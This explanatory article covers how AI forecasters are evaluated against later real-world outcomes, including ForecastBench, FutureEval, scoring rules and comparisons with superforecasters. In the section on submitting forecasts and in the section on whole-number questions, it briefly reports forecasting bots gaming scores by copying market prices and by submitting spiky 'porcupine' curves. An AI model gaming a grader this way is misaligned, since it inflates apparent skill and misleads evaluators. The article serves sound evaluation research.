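# Grading AI systems by later events and real-world outcomes

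## What delayed ground truth is and why AI evaluators use it

Ground truth is the answer against which evaluators score an AI system's output. It is delayed when the answer does not exist, or nobody knows it, at the time the system commits to its output. Weather forecasts have always had delayed ground truth. On Monday a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, and on Tuesday it rains or stays dry. Some evaluators now record an AI system's forecast, its prediction of an experiment or a piece of its work, and grade it later by what happened. In most AI tests, the ground truth exists before the test begins. Interest in later outcomes has grown largely because those tests have had problems.

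### Answer keys and judges

Ground truth usually comes from a fixed answer key or a judge. A key lists the correct response to every question, as in a multiple-choice exam, or consists of automatic checks that a program must pass. When nobody can write a key, or when one would cost too much, a judge grades the output. The judge may be a human expert or, increasingly, another language model.

Answer keys become less reliable when they enter training data. Developers train language models on text from across the internet, where popular tests are posted with their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a check for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other questions from the same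 tests, with their reference answers, although none of these were in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typo in one of them. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. This correction is harsh because the model might have solved some of those items unaided, but two of the other models lost less than two points.

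An answer key can also be wrong. This matters more as models improve, because faulty items make up a growing share of those the models still fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports both problems in a widely used set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source software. The company audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the automatic checks looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name failed. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task text. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

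A judge can grade without an answer key, but it must be able to recognise a right answer, and a judge weaker than the system under test may not. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 10 more. Marked against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B only 90, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Real models also miss some questions that the judge gets right. When the researchers used Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the general-knowledge test MMLU, to judge ten leading models on that test, the ranking was scrambled but not fully reversed.

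Evaluators can correct an AI judge's bias with a small set of true answers. But Dorner and colleagues showed that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best correction method helps no more than doubling the number of true answers would. Giving the judge a reference answer does not fully solve the problem either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that when a reference conflicts with what AI judges learned in training, they tend to grade by what they learned. The errors almost vanished when the researchers swapped in references that matched what the judges had learned, so the judges could evidently follow the grading procedure. Evaluators therefore still need a source of true answers for the newest models.

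### Commit, wait, resolve, score

Evaluators can take the correct answers from future events. They record and date the system's output before anyone knows the outcome, then wait until events settle the answer under criteria published in advance. They score the output with a formula that they also chose in advance.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. At time t, the forecaster uses only information I from before t to state the probability P(Z = 1 | I) that an event Z will happen. The question resolves at a later time τ > t. Because the answer does not exist when the forecast is made, nobody can leak it beforehand, and the grader need not be more capable than the system. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) points out that forecasting questions are hard to answer but become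 easy to grade, whereas people may struggle to evaluate a superior answer to an open problem in philosophy or science however long they wait.

Questions need precise criteria so that later events can settle them. "Will unrest in Niger get worse?" has no clear resolution. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with regularly refreshed questions, instead has a question on whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the current month's figure by a stated date, and takes the answer from a public database of conflicts.

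That question is a forecast of an event, the most common form of the method. A system can also predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Given the design of a trial that compares two reminder letters to late taxpayers, it might state the probability that the friendlier letter brings in more payments, and running the trial would then show whether it does. In a third form, the system does a piece of work instead of making a prediction, and evaluators grade the work by how people receive it. For example, a coding system sends a pull request (a proposed code change) to an open-source project, and the project's maintainers either merge it (add it to the project) or reject it. A merge is still a human judgement, but maintainers have to deal with any bad code they merge, so they have a reason to be careful that a hired marker lacks.

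### Live evaluations and backtests

Evaluators can follow the four steps in real time, which is called a live evaluation, or apply them to past events, which is called a backtest. In a backtest, the system forecasts events whose outcomes the evaluators already know, and it may use only information from before a chosen as-of date. The timeline below shows both for an imaginary model with a training cutoff of January 2026, which is when its developer says its training data end.

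| | January 2026 | March 2026 | June 2026 | December 2026 | March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live evaluation | Training cutoff | | | System commits | Resolution, then score |
| Backtest | Training cutoff | As-of date | Resolution | System runs, score follows at once | |

In the live evaluation, the model cannot have had access to the outcome in March 2027, whatever its training data contain. In the backtest, the outcome has been public for six months when the system runs, so the test relies on the training cutoff to keep the outcome out of the model's training data and on the as-of date to keep it out of any news or search results the model receives.

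Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call the live procedure the gold standard but concede that it can take months or years. A backtest gives a result at once, so developers can compare new models quickly. Zou and colleagues note that nobody today can practise forecasting the Soviet Union's collapse from the viewpoint of 1980, because everyone knows how it ended. A backtest would let a model trained only on text from before 1980 do so. However, backtests are vulnerable to temporal leakage, in which information from after the as-of date reaches the system and improves its score.

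### Scoring a probability

Most forecasts in these tests are probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show whether "70%" was right or wrong. Evaluators need a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score, and an obvious choice can reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a reward equal to the probability that the forecaster assigned to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.7 chance expects a reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 0.7, but 0.7 if she claims to be certain it will happen.

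Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could start "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. He proposed what statisticians now call a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating her true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define such a rule using S(P, Q), the average penalty a forecaster expects if she states P and believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

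For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 always gets 0.25. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
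|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Forecasting 0.9 instead of 0.7 improves the Brier score by 0.08 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 if it does not, so the bolder forecast scores better on average only if the event's true chance is above 0.8. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if she says 0.7 and 0.25 if she says 0.9, where lower is better. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, which is why the rule is strictly proper. No forecaster can remove the second term, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives the example of an honest forecast of 0.6, whose expected score is 0.24, barely better than always saying 0.5. Readers therefore need to know how uncertain the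 questions were to interpret a Brier score.

Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, here both "rain" and "no rain". It therefore runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure for a yes-or-no event. In his example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another and gave the true frequency of rain, 0.3, every time would have scored 0.42.

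The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but its penalty grows without limit as a forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong outcome. Among forecasting platforms, Metaculus uses logarithmic scores and Good Judgment Open uses Brier scores. The choice matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters in different orders even with unlimited data.

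Proper scoring rules also encourage honesty only in forecasters who want the best expected score. A developer who wants first place on a leaderboard may do better by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in 2023 that gives each side an even chance in the coming US presidential election. It could pick one winner and base all its forecasts about American politics in 2025 on that guess. It would have an even chance of doing superbly or failing completely, so it would be much more likely than an honest forecaster to top the leaderboard.

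### From forecasting tournaments to language models

Outside meteorology, the psychologist Philip Tetlock did the most to turn forecasting into a test of judgement. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Harford (2026) recounts that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent Cold War analysts disagreed about fundamentals. Tetlock collected checkable political and economic predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. His 2005 book on the results, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the experts did barely better than random guessing.

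Larger contests followed from 2011 to 2015, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded four geopolitical forecasting tournaments with five university teams. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* quotes a typical question, released in September 2011: "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?" One of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, studied over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project won and beat the simple average of the crowd, in part by training its forecasters to counter common biases. They described such tournaments as contests on equal terms between individuals, teams or algorithms, though language models could not yet take part. The best human forecasters became known as superforecasters.

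The tournaments and the public platforms that grew up alongside them produced thousands of carefully worded questions. ForecastQA (2021), an early attempt to test language models on forecasting, had relied on crowdworkers with no forecasting experience, and many of its questions were ambiguous or nonsensical. Zou and colleagues instead collected 6,707 questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, and released them in 2022 as Autocast. Autocast was a backtest, with test questions that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The models drew on more than 200 gigabytes of news, sorted by date, which excluded anything from after a question had closed or resolved. On true-or-false questions, the best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human crowd's last forecast before closing. These figures are less informative than Brier scores because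 accuracy treats a forecast of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

Autocast became outdated quickly. The following year, *AutoCast++* (2023), which presents a system for finding relevant news, left newer language models out of its Autocast experiments because their training data might have covered the test period. Any fixed set of past events becomes obsolete as training cutoffs advance, so Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench around questions that are still open.

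Evaluators who use open questions must wait for the answers, and by the time they can grade a forecast about 2030, the model that made it will probably be long out of use. With only a few dozen questions, a poor forecaster can also beat a good one by luck. Evaluators can save time by using past events instead, but the system may already have had access to the answers.

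## How a live forecasting benchmark works, from question to score

ForecastBench and FutureEval both run live evaluations on a regular schedule. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects yes-or-no questions automatically and grades any system whose developers submit forecasts. In FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, developers enter automated forecasters, or bots, that compete with one another and with a team of skilled people. The two benchmarks differ at almost every step, including how they compare forecasters.

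### How ForecastBench collects questions

Every night at midnight UTC, ForecastBench's software adds questions to a bank, updates their values and drops any that have resolved. Karger and colleagues filled the bank from two kinds of source. Market questions come from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where someone has already written the question and its resolution criteria. The software prioritises heavily traded questions because these tend to be better written. Dataset questions come from regularly updated records such as ACLED, a database of conflicts, and FRED, a collection of economic statistics. The software generates these by filling in templates, so one source can supply thousands. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions in the original bank.

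Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give examples of market and dataset questions from September 2025. One market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. One dataset question asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the previous year. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, suggests that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something usually happens. Market questions are more often about one-off events, which have no past rate to look up.

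The original rounds had 1,000 questions each. Half of the questions paired two events, such as the US stock market reaching a record high and the country entering a recession, and asked for the probability of every combination. These questions tested whether a forecaster understood how events are linked. Since a relaunch in 2025, each round has had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions.

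### Submitting forecasts

ForecastBench holds a round every two weeks, on a timetable set out by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The software draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due, but developers see them only at midnight UTC on the due date and have 24 hours to reply. Karger and colleagues chose the ten-day gap to leave time for surveys of human forecasters, whose answers are due the same day. They kept the developers' window short to make the test harder to game. The large number of questions also makes it impractical for people to write the answers by hand.

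A system gives one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, covering dates from one week to ten years ahead. If it leaves a dataset question blank, the software enters 0.5, so a developer cannot raise a score by skipping hard questions.

Systems can also receive the price for each market question, recorded when the software drew the question. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. Prices are often accurate, so a model can do well by repeating them. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. ForecastBench therefore has two leaderboards. The Tournament leaderboard allows prices, web search and any other aid, while the Baseline leaderboard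 tests models without them.

The software checks for answers every night. For a dataset question, it takes the figure from the latest version of the data, so the answer can change if the provider revises its records. For a market question, it uses the platform's resolution.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Average Brier scores alone are not enough to compare forecasters who answered different questions, because a forecaster with an easy set could get a better average than a more skilful one with a hard set. A model released in 2026 is tested on different questions from one released in 2024, and the superforecasters on the leaderboard last took part in July 2024.

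ForecastBench corrects for this with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for question i:

Adjusted score = BSᵢ − γᵢ + γ̄

Here BSᵢ is the ordinary Brier score, γᵢ is the question's estimated difficulty and γ̄ is the average difficulty of a reference set. Subtracting γᵢ reduces the penalty for a poor forecast on a hard question and the credit for a good forecast on an easy one. Adding γ̄ returns the result to roughly the scale of an ordinary Brier score.

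The benchmark estimates a question's difficulty, γᵢ, in two ways. On the Tournament leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no market price, so the software fits a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and an error, and the software finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. If good and bad forecasters alike do worse than usual on a question, that question gets a higher number.

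The example below has two imaginary forecasters, each with one market question. Both events happen, and γ̄ is 0.08.

| | Market price | Difficulty γᵢ | Forecast | Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.03 |

Ann has the better Brier score, but she did worse than the market on an easy question, while Ben beat the market on a hard one, so Ben is ahead after the adjustment. His adjusted score is below zero, which can happen on a single question, but the benchmark averages scores over many questions.

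Simulations support the adjustment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's scoring code, cites tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the true ranking of the forecasters was known. Rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score.

However, the formula assumes that a harder question raises everyone's Brier score by the same amount. Dominus checked this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts. When the market's Brier score rose by 0.1, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067. Subtracting the full 0.1 therefore gives forecasters too much credit on questions where the market's score was poor. The effect was tiny for the superforecasters, because their mix of questions gave them little advantage.

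The fixed effects model also needs forecasters whose questions overlap. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare the two through other AI models that had answered some of the same questions as each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that such a comparison is an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. In July 2026, the institute announced a new round with superforecasters for that autumn.

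### The Brier Index

Few people have a feel for what a Brier score of 0.103 means. In March 2026, ForecastBench replaced the score on its leaderboard with the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

where B is the average adjusted Brier score. Higher is better. Perfect forecasts score 100, always saying 0.5 scores 50, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome every time scores 0. A Brier score of 0.103 becomes 67.9, because its square root is about 0.321. A forecaster would get the same index by giving 67.9% to every event that happened and 32.1% to every event that did not.

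The index differs from the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that did not would be on the right side of 50% every time, but would score only 51.

Taking the square root also means that the index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that it was, and corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index is the probability given to what happened, multiplied by 100. As the first section showed, this kind of reward encourages forecasters to exaggerate. The incentive shrinks with more questions, because luck has less effect on the average Brier score. With ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, the forecast with the highest expected index is already very close to 70%. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions, and it takes the square root only after averaging, so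 this did not change its rankings.

The reference difficulty γ̄ causes a larger problem for anyone who follows the index over time. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. Their Brier score was still 0.0173 better than the market's on average, but harder questions in the reference set had raised γ̄ to 0.0769. This gave them an adjusted score of 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596 and an index of 75.6. Leaderboard figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

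By the same arithmetic, a system that resubmitted the market prices in its prompts would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. Dominus also compared runs of the benchmark's own test models with and without the prices. The median score was 68.1 with them and 51.5 without them, barely better than always answering 50%. A score of 68 on market questions can therefore come almost entirely from the market prices.

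### FutureEval's Spring 2026 tournament

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) has three parts: a ranking of AI models that all use the same prompt, tournaments for bots that outside developers build, and a human baseline. The human baseline comes from Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their accuracy and clear explanations of their reasoning. The Spring 2026 tournament, which ran from 7 January to 15 April, included all three.

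Metaculus gave the bots 327 questions. About 56% were yes-or-no, 31% were numeric and 13% were multiple choice. Typical questions were whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus opened one question every two hours, day and night, and closed each after 90 minutes, so the bots had to work without supervision and all had access to much the same news.

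Ten Pros answered a random sample of 100 of these questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes of those three days, so both groups' forecasts counted at the same moment. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying of the kind seen on ForecastBench, where GPT-4.5 had copied market prices.

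A developer's bot may combine several models with its own search tools and prompts, so its score is a poor measure of any one model. To compare models, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same prompt. A typical one searches for news, makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes and how each outcome could come about. It also includes advice to give extra weight to the status quo, which suits these questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as No.

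This design lets Metaculus change one thing at a time. In each of eight pairs, both bots used the same model, but one spent more effort on reasoning. The higher-effort bot scored higher in every pair. If effort made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, though the pairs were not fully independent because they all answered the same questions. Eleven other bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, and no search provider was clearly best. Comparisons between models may still be unfair, because the identical prompt may suit some models better than others.

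### The head-to-head score

To compare bots with Pros, Metaculus combines each group into a team. For a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team is the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. The comparison uses the questions both groups answered, so choosing the team by results on those questions too would have favoured bots that had been lucky on them.

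The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened ÷ Pros' probability of what happened)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A positive score means that the bots did better, and zero means a tie. Suppose the bots say 0.80 and the Pros say 0.70.

| Outcome | Bots' probability of this outcome | Pros' probability of this outcome | Head-to-head score |
|---|---|---|---|
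| The event happens | 0.80 | 0.70 | 100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.70) ≈ +13 |
| The event does not happen | 0.20 | 0.30 | 100 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.30) ≈ −41 |

The bots gain 13 points if the event happens and lose 41 if it doesn't, so they gain on average only if its true chance is above about 75%. They lose about 3 points on average if the Pros' forecast of 70% is right, and gain about 3 if their own forecast of 80% is right. Even a 10-percentage-point disagreement therefore changes the expected score by only a few points, while the outcome of a single question can change the actual score by more than 50.

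The score needs no estimate of difficulty, because both teams answer the same question and a surprising event hurts both. But it only measures a forecaster relative to a particular opponent. Metaculus ranks the bots by peer score, which is also relative because it compares each forecaster with all the others. The peer scores on any question add up to zero, so a bot can improve its score by competing against weaker forecasters. Metaculus uses the total peer score instead of the average so that a bot can't win by getting lucky on a handful of questions. It also gives some questions less weight when their outcomes are likely to be correlated.

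### Annulled questions

Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, so they did not count toward anyone's score. It annulled 29 of the 227 questions that only the bots answered and one of the 100 that the Pros also answered. An ambiguity in that last question prevented a clear resolution.

Resolution criteria fail when something happens that the writer did not foresee. The question about OpenAI concerned an initial registration statement, which a company files to start offering shares to the public in the United States. Companies can first submit a confidential draft, which outsiders might not know exists. Unless the criteria state whether a draft counts, two careful people could resolve the question differently.

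Dates can cause similar trouble. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question about which song was number one on the Billboard chart on 13 July 2023. The chart is weekly, and a model based its answer on the one dated 15 July. A good question would specify which chart to use.

A question can also fail because of a problem with its source. Metaculus used figures from the government's Energy Information Administration to resolve a question on April's average US petrol price. If the agency had stopped publishing the series or changed its method, the resolution criteria would have needed a fallback.

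ForecastBench's templates avoid most arguments about wording, but they tie the answer to whatever the source records. For example, ForecastBench resolves a question about riots in the Philippines using ACLED's count, which omits any riot its researchers miss. Question writers often have to choose between what they care about and a measure that will give a clear answer.

Annulling a bad question is fairer than guessing its answer, but it can bias the test. Unusual events are more likely than ordinary ones to make a question's criteria unworkable, so the remaining questions may be somewhat more predictable than events in general.

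### How bots exploited whole numbers

On a numeric question, a forecaster submits a curve showing how likely each value is, and the score depends on the curve's height at the true value. This works for quantities such as temperature, but some bots exploited it when the answer had to be a whole number, such as the number of aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month.

Suppose a Pro and a bot both see a 5% chance that Airbus will deliver exactly 60 aircraft. The Pro draws a smooth curve, which spreads that 5% between 59.5 and 60.5. The bot puts the same 5% into a spike a tenth as wide, centred on 60, and does the same for every other whole number. If Airbus delivers 60 aircraft, the bot's curve is ten times as high at the true value, even though both forecasters gave that outcome the same probability. The bot loses nothing by leaving the gaps between spikes empty, because Airbus can't deliver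 a fraction of an aircraft.

Metaculus calls the resulting shape a "porcupine distribution". Bots can submit one through the platform's programming interface, but people have to shape their curves by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus found such questions, it converted them to a discrete format, in which forecasters give a probability to each possible count. The Airbus question then had 152 possible answers, one for each number from 0 to 150 and one for anything higher.

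### FutureX, Prophet Arena and LEAF

FutureX tests AI agents, which can search the web and use other tools, on questions that need not have a yes-or-no answer. In *FutureX*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated the collection of questions and the search for answers, tested 25 models and agents, and studied how agents fail, for example by trusting fake web pages. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes weekly rounds with four levels of difficulty, from a choice between a few options to open-ended questions about volatile quantities. Because the questions change every week, scores from different weeks are hard to compare. FutureX therefore publishes an additional eight-week ranking for agents that have entered at least three rounds, according to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026). The ranking uses a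 Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength s and puts the chance that A beats B at s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)). FutureX's main limitation is that agents give an answer without a probability, so its scores, like Autocast's, cannot distinguish a cautious forecast from a confident one.

Prophet Arena separates a model's judgement from its ability to find information. Yang and colleagues take events from the prediction market Kalshi and give every model the same market prices and the same news, gathered by one search agent. Each model forecasts several times before the event resolves. The researchers ignore forecasts from the last three hours, when success depends mostly on having the latest news. They score the models, and the market as a competitor, in three ways. The Brier score measures accuracy. Calibration error measures whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.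 The third measure is the return from betting $1 on whichever side the model considers underpriced. If the price is 60 cents and the model forecasts 0.70, the $1 buys "yes" contracts that pay $1.67 or nothing. A forecast of 0.99 would lead to the same bet, so the return depends on which side of the price the forecast is on, not how far from it. The measures can rank models differently. Of five models the researchers highlight, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best calibration but only the third-best Brier score. Sport made up 76% of the 1,367 events, so the results may not carry over to politics or economics.

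*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much news improves models' forecasts. The models forecast events from Polymarket, future values of electricity demand and the weather, and whether such series or share prices will rise or fall. For the numerical series, each model forecasts once from past figures alone and once with news added. News raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy on three-day weather trends from 46% to 69%. Even with news, every model predicted share prices less accurately than a forecast that repeated the last price.

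Although LEAF's questions are regularly refreshed, it resembles a backtest more than a live evaluation. Its search agent gathers news for dates that have already passed and can pick up articles that reveal the outcome. Tan and colleagues therefore keep a news item only if two other AI agents agree that it is genuine and on when it was published. In an audit of 500 tasks by 47 specialists, this check reduced the number of tasks containing future information from 43 to 8. For event questions, Tan and colleagues describe asking each model for the probability of the outcome that actually occurred, so a model that always answered 100% would get a perfect Brier score.

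## How AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters

In 2024, human experts clearly beat every language model on ForecastBench. By late 2026, neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval showed a clear difference between the best AI systems and the best human forecasters. People now disagree mainly about whether those comparisons are fair and whether they cover the kinds of questions that matter outside tournaments.

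### ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026

Thirty-nine superforecasters supplied ForecastBench's human baseline on 21 July 2024. Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters were more accurate than the best model of the day (p < 0.001), meaning that a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries if the two were equally accurate. The median forecast from members of the public also ranked above every model.

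Bastani and colleagues reported that by October 2025 the public had fallen from second place to 22nd. The superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample. A straight line through the best models' scores suggested that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026. In that survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

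AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On 29 June, a system from Cassi AI moved ahead of them on market questions, according to Dominus. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, since a p-value of 0.14 would be unsurprising even if the superforecasters were somewhat better. The institute said that its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

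Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and filters the results by relevance and date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

### FutureEval's seasons

FutureEval has compared a team of bots with a team of Pros in six seasons. Scores below zero mean that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
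|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The figures up to spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. The interval beside that score follows from his p-value of 0.935.

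Because the score is logarithmic, −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, or about 41% where the Pros said 50%. The first four seasons showed no clear improvement, and in the second quarter of 2025 Metaculus reported that the Pros had won, with a p-value of 0.00001. By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to about 1%, so most of the improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. The gap fell to 0.3% by summer, but that further change is too small to distinguish from chance.

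Individual Pros have kept more of their lead than the Pro team has. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, only four did, though Pros still took six of the top ten places. The rankings use total points, which slightly favours people because bots sometimes miss questions. One spring entry, Preseen-Chestnut, had the fifth-best average of all the Pros and bots but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

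Combining forecasts also helps the bots. Metaculus found that the leading bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team by itself, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Taking the median cancels out some of the individual bots' errors. Adding weak bots eventually lowers the score, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

The bots that now rival Pros are specialised systems. In the first quarter of 2025, a bot that simply gave Metaculus' standard prompt to OpenAI's o1 won the bot tournament. By spring 2026, none of Metaculus' own bots made the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, uses several search services, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question and combines repeated forecasts, according to its developer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind such systems.

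Forecasters disagree about whether AI will now move clearly ahead of the best humans. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that it will not, at least on geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that these events depend so much on chance that trained people are already close to the best possible accuracy. If so, bots should catch up with people and then stop improving, but if people are far from the limit, bots should pass them and keep improving. The two close results in 2026 fit both views, since either season's margin of error could hide a gain of several points.

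### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. That July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and that bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup is open until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet (Metaculus, 2026).

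Places in the Cup are an unreliable guide to skill. Partway through the summer, only two of the people and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. Even de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cup to an exhibition match and does not think it proves that bots are as good as people.

### The 2024 human baseline

A week after the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had reached parity with the best human forecasters, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench was comparing new AI systems with people who had last taken part in 2024. The AI systems and the people answered different questions, so their results on market questions can be compared only by measuring each against the market price. Dominus calculated that the AI system Cassi beat the market's Brier score by 0.0220, while the superforecasters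 beat it by 0.0173 on 57 resolved questions.

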